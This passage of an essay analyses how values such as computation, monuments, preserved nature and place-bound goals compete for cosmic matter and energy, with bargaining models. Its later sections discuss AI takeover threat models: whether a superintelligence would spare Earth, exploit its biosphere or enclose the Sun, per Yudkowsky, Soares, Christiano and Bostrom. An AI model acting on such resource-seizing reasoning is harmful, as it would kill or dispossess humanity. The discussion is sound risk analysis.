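The natural place to dump the heat is the microwave radiation left over from the early universe, which fills all of space at 2.725 K. At that temperature, erasing a bit takes at least about 2.6 × 10^-23 joules, roughly a hundredth of the minimum at room temperature. One joule could then erase about 4 × 10^22 bits.

This price in joules applies when the heat goes into surroundings at a fixed temperature. Bennett and his co-authors point out that the price in negentropy is simpler, since one bit of negentropy always erases one bit of error. The two buckets of water could pay for about 7 × 10^24 erasures before they reached the same temperature, without passing any heat to the sky. (Whether a civilisation should wait for a colder universe before it computes is a separate dispute, in which Bennett and colleagues note that galaxy-sized art projects need negentropy just as computation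 does.)

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's minimum applies only to steps that destroy information. A computer that adds 2 and 3 and keeps only the 5 has destroyed some, because 5 could also have come from 1 and 4. If it keeps the 2 as well, it can run the step backwards, and in principle such a step uses no negentropy. Charles Bennett, the first of the three critics, showed in 1973 that any computation can be made up of reversible steps. The computer saves every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then retraces its steps until its memory is back where it started. In theory, it then needs to use negentropy only to set up the input and write down the answer.

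In practice, computing still uses energy in other ways. New memory arrives in a random state, and blanking it takes kT ln 2 of energy per bit. Stray heat and quantum tunnelling also flip bits occasionally. A computer can move a wrong bit into a spare one, but sooner or later it runs out of spares and has to erase them. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that even a civilisation at the limits of physics will have to erase some bits and will eventually run out of the means to do so.

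Bennett and colleagues add a cost that this account leaves out. Something has to push a real computer forward through its steps, and the faster it goes, the more negentropy each step uses. If a step takes time τ, this friction costs a/τ, for some constant a. Errors meanwhile build up at a steady rate, so correcting them costs bτ per step, for some constant b. The total,

a/τ + bτ,

is lowest when τ = √(a/b), and it then equals 2√(ab). A slower machine would waste more on errors, and a faster one would waste more on friction. To halve the minimum, engineers would have to cut the error rate to a quarter.

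Matter can partly substitute for negentropy. Heavier and larger storage suffers fewer errors, and reversible computing needs extra memory for intermediate results. Someone who cares only about computation and is short of negentropy can therefore still use more matter.

A computer needs matter to store bits and negentropy to erase them, but the two needs differ greatly in size. A kilogram of memory with one bit per atom takes only about 260 joules to erase completely at today's cosmic background temperature. Converting a second kilogram entirely into energy would supply enough to erase the first more than 300 trillion times. Whether a computer's owner would prefer more matter or more negentropy depends mostly on how often the memory has to change.

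### What different values use most

Someone who wants the universe to hold as much recorded knowledge as possible needs a lot of memory but rarely has to rewrite it, so they will run short of mass first, as a builder of monuments would. Someone who wants as many happy experiences as possible, in minds that run on computers, needs memory that changes constantly, so they are more likely to run short of negentropy. The table gives a rough guide to these and other values.

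| What someone wants most of | What it mainly takes | What they could give up at little loss |
|---|---|---|
| Monuments and other objects | Mass | Most of the energy |
| Stored knowledge | Mass, for memory | Most of the energy |
| Happy minds run on computers | Negentropy, and some memory | Scenery, and habitable planets as such |
| Life on natural planets | Rocky planets near suitable stars | Gas, black holes, dark matter |
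| Untouched nature | Regions that nobody else uses | Whatever lies outside those regions |

The habitable planets and beautiful stretches of the cosmos on Forethought's list are scarce, existing things rather than amounts of mass or energy. In the supercluster figures, stars and planets together hold about 5% of the ordinary matter and nearly all the rest is gas, so someone who wanted to run computers could leave every star and planet alone and still have about 95%. This assumes that gathering such thin gas yields more resources than it uses, and nobody knows whether it does. Sandberg and colleagues count the gas as a less certain resource than planets and stars.

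The same arrangement would not satisfy someone who wants as many monuments as possible, because gas can be made into monuments too. People who want particular natural objects are much easier to accommodate than people who want mass.

*What kinds of grand futures are there?*, a blog post written alongside a book on humanity's long-term potential, also finds that different goals make very different physical demands. People who want to protect life on Earth might build on an enormous scale to do so without settling space. People who want to maximise happiness might race to turn as much matter as possible into hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce the most pleasure possible. Those who care most about deep thought might move galaxies together into permanent clusters full of computers.

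The last two groups both want computation, but they want it structured differently. Happy minds can run separately, while a single vast train of thought needs its parts to communicate. In the supercluster that Sandberg and colleagues describe, a message takes 326 million years to cross. The expansion of the universe will also carry most galaxies permanently out of contact with each other. A galaxy beyond contact would be almost useless to the thinkers but as good as any other for producing local happiness, so the two groups could divide the universe with fairly little conflict, though they would still compete for all the matter within a single cluster.

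Knowledge can also be shared without being lost, unlike the resources used to produce it. Tegmark imagines two civilisations that both want to prove as many beautiful theorems as possible. They can exchange their results instead of fighting. This works if they value someone having found the proof, but if each wants as many separate copies of it as possible, they still compete for memory.

### Iron for one side and energy for the other

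An invented example shows how much depends on the available technology. A sculptor wants as much iron as possible for statues. A programmer wants to run as many happy minds as possible. For simplicity, assume she already has enough memory and needs only energy. Between them they have 1,000 kilograms of hydrogen.

Nuclear fusion joins light atoms into heavier ones and turns a little of their mass into energy. Iron is roughly where this stops paying. A hydrogen atom weighs 1.00783 atomic mass units, while an atom of iron-56, the commonest kind of iron, weighs 55.93494 units, or 0.99884 for each of the 56 particles in its nucleus. Fusing hydrogen all the way to iron therefore frees about 0.89% of the mass. (*Astrophysical Black Holes* (2019) gives 0.7% for this, but that is the yield of fusing hydrogen to helium, as in *Kinetic Effects on Turbulence Driven by the Magnetorotational Instability*,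 a study of gas falling into black holes.)

Suppose fusion is the best process anyone has. The programmer and the sculptor both want to fuse all the hydrogen, because that gives her the most energy and him the most iron. Afterwards she has the energy from 8.9 kilograms of mass, about 8 × 10^17 joules, and he has 991 kilograms of iron. He needs some of the energy for his work, but even melting all the iron would take only a few billionths of that energy. Neither could have done noticeably better alone, so their Pareto frontier is practically a single point, as it was for the two sides that wanted different galaxies.

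Now suppose they can also reach a black hole. Gas drawn towards one usually goes into orbit and forms a disc. Collisions within the disc heat the gas, which radiates energy as it spirals inwards, until it reaches the innermost stable orbit and falls in. The closer that orbit is to the hole, the more energy the gas radiates before falling in, and the orbit is very close if the hole spins fast. According to *Astrophysical Black Holes*, the process converts 5.7% of the gas's mass to energy if the hole isn't spinning and up to 42% if it spins as fast as theory allows, though 20% to 30% is more realistic for high spins. *Black Holes at Work* (2009) puts the highest plausible figure at 32%.

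Matter releases energy as it falls into the black hole, so iron works as well as hydrogen, but nobody can make a statue from iron that has fallen in. The programmer now has a strong reason to want the sculptor's iron. The table lists the programmer's energy as the mass that would produce it if completely converted.

| Best process after fusion | Programmer's best result from everything | Share of it she gets if the sculptor keeps all the iron |
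|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 kg | 100% |
| Black hole without spin (5.7%) | 65 kg | 14% |
| Highest plausible spin (32%) | 326 kg | 2.7% |
| Theoretical maximum spin (42%) | 425 kg | 2.1% |
| Complete conversion | 1,000 kg | 0.9% |

With a 32% process, dividing the iron equally gives the sculptor half of his best result and the programmer 51% of hers. Their different goals now help them very little, since this result is hardly better than dividing a hundred identical galaxies between two linear values.

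Complete conversion may never be possible. In the early 1970s the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, following a suggestion by Robert Geroch, described an engine that lowers a weight slowly towards a black hole on a strong wire. *Magnetically Arrested Disk*, a paper on a more efficient kind of gas flow, gives the fraction of the weight's energy that becomes work:

η = 1 − √(1 − 1/r)

Here r is the distance at which the operator lets go, as a multiple of the black hole's radius. Letting go at twice the radius gives 29%, and letting go at 1.01 times the radius gives 90%. No known material could make a wire strong enough. Tegmark also describes an engine that would compress ordinary matter until it reached a couple of quadrillion degrees, hot enough for nearly all of its mass to turn into energy, as he believes happened in the early universe. The sculptor's iron is worth taking even if nobody builds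 either machine, because an ordinary accretion disc, the kind that already powers quasars, can extract enough energy from it.

The example follows a general rule. Suppose one side has an amount y of the input it needs, and the other has an amount x of a different input. A process turns each unit of the second input into η units of the first. If the first side's value is linear and it leaves the other's input alone, the share of its best possible result that it gets is

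y / (y + ηx)

This is close to 1 only if ηx is small compared with y. Even an inefficient process can create serious rivalry if the other side's stock is large enough. The black hole without spin wastes more than 94% of the mass, but the programmer still loses most of the energy she could have had if she leaves the iron alone, because the iron's mass-energy is over a hundred times the energy released by fusion.

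The rule can also produce different results for the two sides. Even if the sculptor could turn all the programmer's fusion energy back into matter, he would gain less than 1%, so he has little reason to want it. But she may gain a great deal by taking his iron.

Today's markets may make demand for matter and demand for energy look easier to separate than they would be with better technology. By Tegmark's figures, today's nuclear reactors extract at most about 0.08% of the energy in their fuel's mass, and digesting a candy bar releases about a ten-billionth of the energy in its mass. Nobody uses steel as fuel, so steel and electricity are now largely distinct inputs, apart from the electricity used in steelmaking. That may change if people can extract energy from steel by throwing it into a black hole.

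### The case for a common currency

If technology can turn almost any resource into almost any other, resources become more interchangeable, like money. Today's markets sell tens of thousands of different resources, but Tegmark expects that life at the limits of technology would need "mainly one fundamental resource", ordinary matter, because everything it might want to build is made of the same particles. Once it had found the best use for the matter it had, it could do more only by getting more matter.

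Sandberg and colleagues argue for a similar common measure. They assume that "nearly all goals benefit from more resources" and that the capacity to process and store information is a good measure of how much value anyone can create. They reason that a theory of value must assign value either to states of the world or to actions. Producing a good state, such as a happy mind or a library, takes resources. An action with any discernible effect changes the world, which is a change of information. So even someone who values acting more than the result is, in this sense, processing information.

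This is plausible for happiness and knowledge, but the step about actions is weaker. A pilgrimage involves processing information, as everything does, but processing a million times as much would not make it a better pilgrimage. To show that computation is a common currency, one would need to show that more of it allows more of what people value, not just that every valuable activity uses some. Sandberg and colleagues allow for this objection. Towards the end of the paper, they ask what would follow if someone could turn energy into value without computation, and whether physics limits the value that a kilogram of matter can embody, as it limits the bits it can store. They call this an interesting line of investigation but don't answer either question.

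Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, give a more modest reason to think that all values need matter. They argue that a finite universe can contain only a finite amount of value, partly because beings whose welfare matters are physical and so need mass. Anyone who wants more such beings therefore needs matter, but this doesn't establish how much of one kind of value is worth a given amount of another.

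They also mention in passing that the same atoms may be part of two or more valuable things. If engineers learned to store one bit per atom in solid iron, the sculptor's 991 kilograms of statues could hold about 10^28 bits without looking any different. He and someone who wanted to store knowledge might then share all the iron. Convertible resources lead to rivalry only when each use excludes the others, as dropping a statue into a black hole does.

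### When a substitute won't do

Some people want particular objects, and no amount of equivalent matter would satisfy them. Forethought imagines a multi-millionaire who wants to own every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. Some museums and sentimental owners refuse to sell, but he may still get most of the coins, because the other collectors would rather have his money.

Suppose the other party is a scrap dealer who wants silver. The collector's insistence on these coins does nothing to protect them, since the dealer could melt them down as easily as any other silver. They are safe because the dealer can do just as well with other silver, and because there are few coins compared with all the silver in the world. If the collector wanted every piece of silver that anyone had ever mined, his wishes would be just as specific, but the dealer would lose her business. (Sacred sites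 are a similar case, though there it is mainly the place that people can't replace.)

The same reasoning applies to people who care what minds and worlds are made of. *Stratified Utopia* distinguishes values for which the atoms matter from values for which only the computation matters. In the future it sketches, people in the inner regions have biological or mechanical bodies, while those farther out live in virtual worlds with whatever physics works best. Someone who wants real forests will turn down a simulated one, however detailed, but someone content with simulation can use a forest's atoms as readily as any others.

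Biological people also need far more matter than simulated ones. Sandberg and Manheim calculate that the mass of the Milky Way and its surroundings, about 3 × 10^42 kilograms, would make 4 × 10^40 people of 70 kilograms each, ignoring their need for air, food and gravity. (Most of that mass is dark matter, so the real number would be much smaller.) At one bit per atom, the matter in one such person could store around 7 × 10^27 bits, probably enough for a vast number of simulated people. Someone who wants as many living bodies as possible competes for every kilogram with someone who wants simulated people, and gets far fewer lives from it. Someone who wants only a few billion living people on one planet would leave almost all the matter for simulations.

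The compromise over iron would also need changing, because living bodies consist mostly of oxygen, carbon and hydrogen. If the programmer stopped the fusion at oxygen, she would still free 0.81% of the mass as energy, compared with 0.89% for iron. If she left a mixture suitable for human bodies, including some unfused hydrogen, she would get about a fifth less energy. Both sides could still do well, as long as nobody had a use for black holes.

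Dark matter might allow the clearest division by kind of material. It makes up about 85% of the mass in the supercluster estimate. If someone found a way to release its energy, the programmer could use it, while people who wanted statues or bodies could not. She could then leave them all the atoms and give up only about 15% of the mass. But no one knows how to gather and use dark matter on this scale.

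Wanting different kinds of matter can also create new disagreements. When galaxies collide, some of their gas, stars and dark matter escape into intergalactic space. Sandberg and colleagues consider whether a civilisation might steer a galaxy out of the way by throwing off part of the galaxy's mass. Someone who could use dark matter might favour this, but a sculptor, who can use only ordinary matter, might object if ordinary matter had to power the manoeuvre.

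### Untouched nature

By the test for rivalry, people who want to leave part of nature untouched compete with everyone who has another use for it, even though they use up none of it themselves. Their goal requires everyone else to stay away, so ore inside a protected mountain is as unavailable to the sculptor as ore that somebody has already made into staples.

People can share a preserved galaxy in a way they can't share energy. A million people can want the same galaxy left as it is without leaving each other with less. Supporters of preservation therefore conflict more with people who want other things done with the galaxy than with each other.

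How much outsiders lose depends on how much has to stay untouched. Bennett and colleagues suggest, rather lightly, that a civilisation powerful enough to use most matter for its own purposes might keep a few stars and supernovae as a public art project, which would take only a small fraction of its resources. Protecting every planet would also take little mass, but a planet with life needs its star, which may be hundreds of thousands of times heavier, so the protected area has to include far more matter than the preservers themselves care about.

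The answer also depends on what counts as leaving nature alone. Sandberg and colleagues use an estimate that about 2.5% of the matter that forms stars ends up in black holes. The sculptor loses that matter for good, though the programmer may still be able to draw energy from it. The sculptor could prevent some of the loss by scattering dust into gas clouds, so that they broke up into smaller stars instead of the very heavy ones that collapse. A preserver who values the clouds as they are would regard this as damage, even though the sculptor used hardly any material and took nothing away.

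Preservers can also disagree with each other. The Sun is slowly growing brighter and will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. Someone who values the Earth's living things would want to shield them, while someone who values nature without interference might prefer to let them die out. If the second person objects to human interference anywhere in the cosmos, their values conflict with the sculptor's and the programmer's, whatever matter those two use.

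## Values tied to particular places

Someone who wants iron can use atoms from any galaxy, but someone who wants to protect the Earth can't accept another planet in its place. If some people care mainly about what happens near home, and others care equally about every part of the universe, the two groups could divide the universe by distance, and each might give up very little.

In the most cited proposal of this kind, a common-sense majority shapes the Milky Way and total utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach. Forethought adds that trade might bring this about even if one group were much smaller than the other. How close the utilitarians would come to full satisfaction depends on the Milky Way's share of the reachable universe.

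### The Milky Way's share

Because the expansion of space is speeding up, nothing that leaves Earth today can ever reach the most distant galaxies. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates that light sent now could eventually reach any galaxy currently within 16.5 billion light years. This region, which he calls the affectable universe, contains less than 5% of the galaxies we can observe. Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already outside it, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025).

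Each year the boundary moves inwards by about one light year, and Ord estimates that about three galaxies pass out of reach. A sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years loses three parts in 16.5 billion of its volume when its radius shrinks by one light year. If that lost volume held three galaxies, the whole sphere holds roughly 16.5 billion, which is close to the 20 billion that *No Easy Eutopia* gives.

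The Milky Way is one of about 20 billion reachable galaxies, but it is larger than most. The reachable galaxies contain at least 10^21 stars, or about 50 billion each on average, while the Milky Way has between 100 and 400 billion. It therefore contains at most about one in 2.5 billion of the reachable stars.

The Milky Way's share would be larger if spacecraft were slower, because fewer galaxies would be within reach. At half the speed of light, a craft gets half as far as light does, so it can reach an eighth of the volume, or about 2.5 billion galaxies. At a tenth of the speed of light, it can reach about 20 million. Other civilisations may also get to some galaxies first. *Stratified Utopia* cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues in which humanity would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even with 100,000, giving up the Milky Way would reduce the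 total for a linear value by only a thousandth of 1%. Ord warns that his limits assume the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. If it doesn't, more galaxies may be within reach, and the Milky Way's share would be even smaller.

The boundary could also go around the Local Group, the 55 galaxies, including ours, that gravity will hold together as all the others drift away. If the majority kept the whole Local Group, the utilitarians would give up about one part in 360 million. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years nothing will be able to travel between such groups, so neither side could then cross the border.

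The utilitarians could easily lose more from a delay than from giving up the Milky Way. If the majority held up their first launch by a year, about three galaxies would pass out of reach. The utilitarians also have a special use for the Sun, because *On Eating the Sun*, a post on why an advanced civilisation might take the Sun apart to build computers, points out that it contains most of the mass within four light years. The next star, Proxima Centauri, is about 4.25 light years away, and about 13 more galaxies would be out of reach by the time even a very fast craft arrived. The majority would probably refuse to give up the Sun because, as a reader of the post replies, most people will want to go on living on Earth in their physical bodies. Thirteen galaxies out of 20 billion is still a small loss, but it means that the utilitarians should bargain harder over when and where they can launch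 than over who owns the Milky Way.

### Near and distant resources

*Stratified Utopia* generalizes this division by sorting resources as well as values. "Proximal" resources are near Earth in space and time, and "distal" resources are those in distant galaxies and the far future. People with mundane values want proximal resources because human-scale quantities are enough for them and they care about the physical things around them. Exotic values can be satisfied just as well with distal resources, which are far more plentiful.

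The universe then divides into shells around the Earth. In the innermost shell, people drive to school, work ordinary jobs and go to parties, but there are no factory farms and no extreme poverty. A little farther out, people live for centuries. The outermost shells, beyond the virtual worlds, hold whatever arrangement of matter best serves the exotic values, and that arrangement might not include any minds.

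Four premises support the prediction that something like this will happen:

- Efficient allocation: when values care about different resources, each resource goes to the values that care about it most.
- Value composition: mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the division takes place.
- Resource compatibility: at that time, they still want different resources.
- Persistence: the division lasts.

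The author argues that resources could be allocated efficiently in several ways. In a market, people with mundane values would sell their claims to distant galaxies in return for guarantees about the region near Earth. In a war, each side would use most of its strength to fight for the places it cared about. A single ruler who held both kinds of value would use each resource for whichever value it served best.

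The claim about war is the least convincing. One reader objected that a war would probably end with the winner taking everything, and that a winner who cares only about exotic values has no reason to leave the region near Earth to the loser. The essay partly concedes this under value composition, accepting that no mechanism produces a division if one value dominates the rest. The argument works best for people who already have secure claims to something and can therefore trade.

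### How much separation is worth

A note in the essay puts numbers on the benefit. Let x be the fraction of near resources that goes to exotic values, and y the fraction of distant resources that does. The utilities of the mundane and exotic sides are

U_m = 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

U_e = x + 100y

The mundane side values the near resources at 100 and the distant ones at 1, and the exotic side does the reverse. A side that took everything would get 101. If they split both kinds of resource equally, each gets 50.5. If the mundane side takes everything near and the exotic side takes everything distant, each gets 100, or 99% of its maximum. If each takes what the other prefers, each gets 1.

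Two standard bargaining rules lead to full separation here. Nash bargaining selects the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what they would have without a deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

The weight of 100 is only an illustration. With a general weight w, each side's maximum is w + 1, an equal split gives each side (w + 1)/2, and full separation gives each side w. The gain from separating is therefore

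w − (w + 1)/2 = (w − 1)/2

| Weight w | Equal split | Full separation | Gain | Gain as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 17% |
| 10 | 5.5 | 10 | 4.5 | 41% |
| 100 | 50.5 | 100 | 49.5 | 49% |

When w is 1, the two sides can gain nothing by exchange, just like the two linear values with a hundred identical galaxies. The gain is always less than 50% of the maximum, because an equal split already gives each side half. Fairly modest differences in taste produce much of this gain, and a side that cares ten times as much about one region as about the other gets most of it.

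The same arithmetic works for groups of very different sizes. Suppose the exotic side starts with a share s of both kinds of resource. Without a deal it gets s(w + 1), and with full separation it gets w, so it gains from separating whenever

s < w/(w + 1)

If w is 100, a side that owns 99% of everything does slightly better by trading all its near resources for the other side's 1% of the distant ones. The other side's result rises from about 1 to 100. If w is 2, the stronger side gains from this trade only if it starts with less than two-thirds of everything. This supports Forethought's remark about small minorities, but it assumes that the stronger side respects the weaker side's property rather than taking it and giving nothing in return.

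Using one weight for both sides also makes the exotic side look more attached to the Earth than it would be if its values were linear. If those values are linear in the number of galaxies and the near region is the Milky Way, the distant resources are worth about 20 billion times as much to the exotic side as the near ones. Losing the near region would hardly matter to it, however strongly the mundane side felt about that region.

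Distance doesn't reduce competition between two groups with linear values that both want the rest of the universe. Even if the paperclip-maker and the staple-maker both leave the Milky Way alone, they compete for every other galaxy. Forethought therefore expects little gain from trade when most of the prevailing views are linear and don't discount the future. It adds that differences in caution might help a little, because nobody may be able to find out in advance whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. A cautious group might prefer fewer galaxies closer to home, while a group that cared only about the average result could accept a larger number of uncertain ones.

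### Two claims on one site

Some people value a particular place that only one group can have. *Stratified Utopia* gives Jerusalem, Mecca and the Ganges as examples of places that believers would not exchange for a simulation or an equivalent site elsewhere. As long as only one religion wants a site, this attachment makes it easier to keep groups separate, since its followers have no reason to want distant galaxies instead. But in reply to a reader, the author mentions the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where some people would mourn if the Third Temple were never built and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make way for it.

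Suppose each group values the site at 100 and everything else in the universe at 1. The group that gets the site has at least 100. The other has at most 1, even if it gets everything else as compensation. If they toss a coin for the site and divide everything else equally, each can expect 50.5, which is no better than the result without a deal in the earlier example. More resources wouldn't help, because both groups want the same site and the Earth already has plenty of stone for temples.

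The two groups could do better only by sharing the site, which might work if, for instance, each cared most about a different part of it. Sharing fails if one group regards the other's building as a desecration anywhere on the hill, because their values are then opposed and they are no longer competing only for space.

People with mundane values may also want a say in who their neighbours are. One reader asked whether anyone who wanted to live forever, or to have a mechanical body, would have to leave Earth. The author thought a bargain might well require it, unless people with mundane values did not mind living next to immortal robots. Values tied to a place can therefore lead people to exclude others from a region even when there is plenty of room.

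Separation also fails when someone with cosmic ambitions cares about the Earth in particular. The author gives the example of a ranking that assigns −1 to any future with suffering on Earth and 0 to every other future. Distant galaxies can't compensate someone with this ranking for anything. The author has no good answer to such cases but thinks they are rare.

The reader replied that real people already come close. Some believe that wild nature is full of suffering and others that it has value in itself, so somebody will be badly disappointed in any future. The author answers that people in the first group usually object to suffering wherever it happens, and so care much more about the rest of the universe than about the Earth. This answer works for people who add up suffering across all planets. They should accept a deal in which the nature-lovers keep the Earth as it is and promise not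 to spread wildlife to a thousand other worlds. Someone who feels a special responsibility for animals on Earth would refuse that deal.

### A home planet with a use for distant galaxies

An agent that cares only about one planet may still want the resources of all the others. Bostrom's home-planet agent would gather distant resources for defence, and would also use them to build computers that worked out better and better ways to arrange the planet. He argues that this could continue indefinitely, despite steeply declining returns, because self-copying probes would make it easy to gather more. Even an agent with a very limited goal might keep acquiring resources. If it only had to make 32 paperclips, it could use more resources to keep checking that there were 32.

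Bostrom also considers an agent that discounts the future. Discounting need not make this agent stop expanding. Resources it would acquire in the distant future are worth almost nothing to it now, but so are the resources it would use to launch a probe in 100 million years, because it discounts both by the same factor.

If Bostrom is right, the home-planet agent and a linear value are rivals over distant galaxies by the strict test, since both could do better with more of them. But the home-planet agent may want far fewer galaxies, and Ord's limits already make most of the reachable ones useless to it. A signal sent from Earth can reach a galaxy 16 billion light years away, but no reply could ever get back, because the space between would have expanded too much. Round trips are possible only within half the radius of the affectable universe, a region with an eighth of the volume. A computer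 built farther away could never send its results home. A fortress there would be useless too, because an attacker who set out from there after it was built could never reach Earth. An agent that cares only about its home planet therefore has no use for seven-eighths of the reachable universe.

How much of the remaining eighth it wants depends on how quickly its returns fall. As an illustration, suppose that with r galaxies it falls short of its ideal by ε/r, so that doubling its galaxies halves the shortfall. Let ε be one in a million. After the first galaxy, all the others together can then improve its result by at most a millionth. A linear value gains 1/N from each galaxy, where N is 20 billion. If we score each side from 0 to 1 and look for the division with the highest total, the home-planet agent should receive galaxies until the next one would add more to the other side's score:

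ε/r² = 1/N, so r = √(εN) ≈ 141

If the home-planet agent gets 141 galaxies and the linear value gets the rest, each falls short of its best result by about seven parts in a billion. Even if ε is 1, meaning that an agent with one galaxy has achieved nothing, the home-planet agent's share is only about 141,000 galaxies, or seven in every million.

Competition would be more serious if the value of additional galaxies declined more slowly. Suppose the home-planet agent's score rises from 0 with one galaxy to 1 with the 2.5 billion it can use, and every doubling adds the same amount. The division with the highest combined score then gives it about 920 million galaxies, nearly 5% of all those within reach. Each side gets about 95% of its best result, which is still much better than the 50% that two linear values would each get from an equal split.

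Bostrom's argument is about an agent without serious rivals. Such an agent may as well take a galaxy that improves its planet very slightly, because it has no better use for its probes. If an agent with linear values also wants the galaxy, the first agent could do better by giving it up in return for help with its own defences. The main exception is an agent that doesn't trust its trading partner. It may want as many galaxies as its partner has, even if it has little other use for them.

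### Would an indifferent value spare the Earth?

People who live in a small region also need the cosmic side to leave them alone. The region's small size might seem to protect them, because the cosmic side would lose little by sparing one planet when it has billions of galaxies. Tipler made this argument from abundance.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an agent has reason to exploit the Earth if doing so yields more resources than it uses up, however many are available elsewhere. They estimate that each square metre of land receives about 10^7 joules of sunlight a day, and that the living things on it contain about 10^8 joules of chemical energy. Burning all the living things would therefore yield as much energy as ten days of sunlight. That isn't much, but people already get more energy from the Earth than they use to extract it, with far cruder technology, so a more advanced agent should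 be able to as well.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares adds that taking only the Sun would be enough to kill us. If the agent surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky took up the same question in a 2024 essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light, so an agent that left a gap in its Dyson sphere for us would lose less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of his $170 billion. Being able to afford it easily gives Arnault no reason to hand it over.

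Yudkowsky also considers whether people could pay for their sunlight. According to the theory of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In his example, Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. By trading buns for hot dogs, Freedonia cuts the work it needs to supply itself from 26 hours to 25, and Sylvania cuts its own from 50 to 45. But the theory assumes that both countries keep their land. It doesn't imply that Sylvania's hot dogs are worth more to Freedonia than Sylvania's land. Similarly, when cars replaced horses, many horses' work was no longer worth the cost of their hay.

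On LessWrong, where the essay appeared as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, readers disputed its comparison with Arnault. One pointed out that he has given about $100 million to charity, around 0.1% of his net worth. Another objected that humanity would only be asking to keep something it already has. On this view, humanity is more like the founder of a company that made $77 a year before Arnault took it over and made it enormously profitable. The founder now asks for a $77 pension, and most people would expect Arnault to agree.

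Those replies concern what Arnault cares about, a question Yudkowsky had set aside. He later explained that he was disputing only the inference that Earth is safe because the solar system is large. Arnault could spend $77 on anything if he wanted to, but we can infer little about what he wants from his wealth.

### Cheap to spare and worth sparing

An agent spares a region if, by its own ranking, it gains more from the region's survival than it loses by sparing it. Abundance can make that loss an extremely small fraction of the most the agent could achieve. But an agent that is indifferent to the region and has nothing to gain from it won't accept even a tiny loss to spare it. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that abundance alone does not protect anyone.

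The size of c still matters, because it determines how much concern would be enough. In a reply to Soares, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimates that killing everyone could increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference for or against our survival would matter more than the resources. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people willingly spend more than that to protect the environment or respect gods they doubt exist. Carl Shulman, another researcher, agrees with almost all of this.

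An AI pursuing a cosmic value would give up very little sunlight by sparing the Earth. The Sun is one of at least 10^21 reachable stars, so the Earth's share of its light is less than one part in 10^30 of what the AI could collect. A gap in the Dyson sphere would not be enough to spare us, because, as one reader noted, waste heat from the collectors would also warm the Earth. The AI would lose far more through delay. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth liveable would slow its expansion by closer to a month than a year. At Ord's rate of three galaxies lost a year, a month's delay would lose a quarter of a galaxy, or about one part in 80 billion of the reachable total.

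A slight concern protects a region only if it is tied to that region or its inhabitants and can be satisfied there. Suppose an agent values both paperclips and happy people linearly, but values a galaxy of people only a billionth as much as a galaxy of paperclips. It would keep nobody alive, because it would get more value from every kilogram of matter as paperclips. If it instead attached a billionth of all the value it could achieve to the survival of the people already on Earth, it would spare them, because their survival would be worth about 80 times the value it would lose by sparing them.

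Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans. He expects such an AI to build an improved version of us, much as people who preserve nature might change it to suit their tastes. Slight preferences could also be hostile. One of Yudkowsky's readers asked why, if a trillionth of an AI's values were kindness, another trillionth would not be pleasure in its enemies' suffering. Christiano himself mentions an AI that wants to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

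Trade could also raise b, but only if the inhabitants have something the agent can't get elsewhere using fewer resources. Their labour is unlikely to qualify, because the agent could build better workers from the same matter. Legal claims to distant galaxies would be worth more if the agent respects them, and in Forethought's arrangement the common-sense majority would have such claims to trade. Several of Yudkowsky's readers suggest that an AI might spare us in case it later met other powerful beings who judged it by how it had treated its creators. If it put the chance of this at one in a million and thought a thousandth of its resources depended on the judgment, its expected gain from sparing us would again be about 80 times the resources it gave up. Soares finds such scenarios relatively implausible, and they also require those beings to reward mercy.

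These losses are small for an agent, or a whole society of agents, that can safely wait a month. Christiano thinks that if people die after an AI takeover, the most likely reason is a conflict between powerful AI systems, in which each needs to grow quickly or seize resources to win. A few days' lead hardly changes how many galaxies they can reach in total, but it could give one of them a much larger share. An AI in such a race might therefore lose a lot by sparing the Earth.

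## Values tied to particular times

An agent that can safely wait a month loses very little by sparing the Earth, and an agent that doesn't care when things happen could wait much longer. Other value systems place more value on results that come soon. Someone with a pure time preference might control resources in the near future and leave them afterward to people who value every century equally.

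Suppose solar collectors supply the same amount of energy every year for a billion years, and nobody can store it. One value system discounts at 1% a year, so it values a unit of energy next year at 0.99 of a unit now, a unit the year after at 0.99², and so on. Another doesn't discount at all. If the impatient side gets all the energy for the first 500 years, it achieves

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

of its best possible result. The patient side takes everything afterwards and loses one part in two million. This is almost as good as dividing the universe by distance, but it assumes that nobody can use up the later supply early, and that the people of the first era leave on time.

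### Trading early for late

The two sides gain less from such a deal when the eras are equally long. Suppose the collectors yield 100 units this century and 100 in the next, and each side owns half of both. The impatient side values a unit next century at a tenth of a unit now:

U_impatient = c_1 + 0.1c_2

U_patient = c_1 + c_2

Here c_1 and c_2 are the units a side uses in each century. The impatient side could get at most 110, and the patient side at most 200.

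| Arrangement | Impatient side (now, later) | Share of its best | Patient side (now, later) | Share of its best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 50, 50 | 50% | 50, 50 | 50% |
| 50 later units for 21 now | 71, 0 | 64.5% | 29, 100 | 64.5% |
| Complete separation | 100, 0 | 91% | 0, 100 | 50% |

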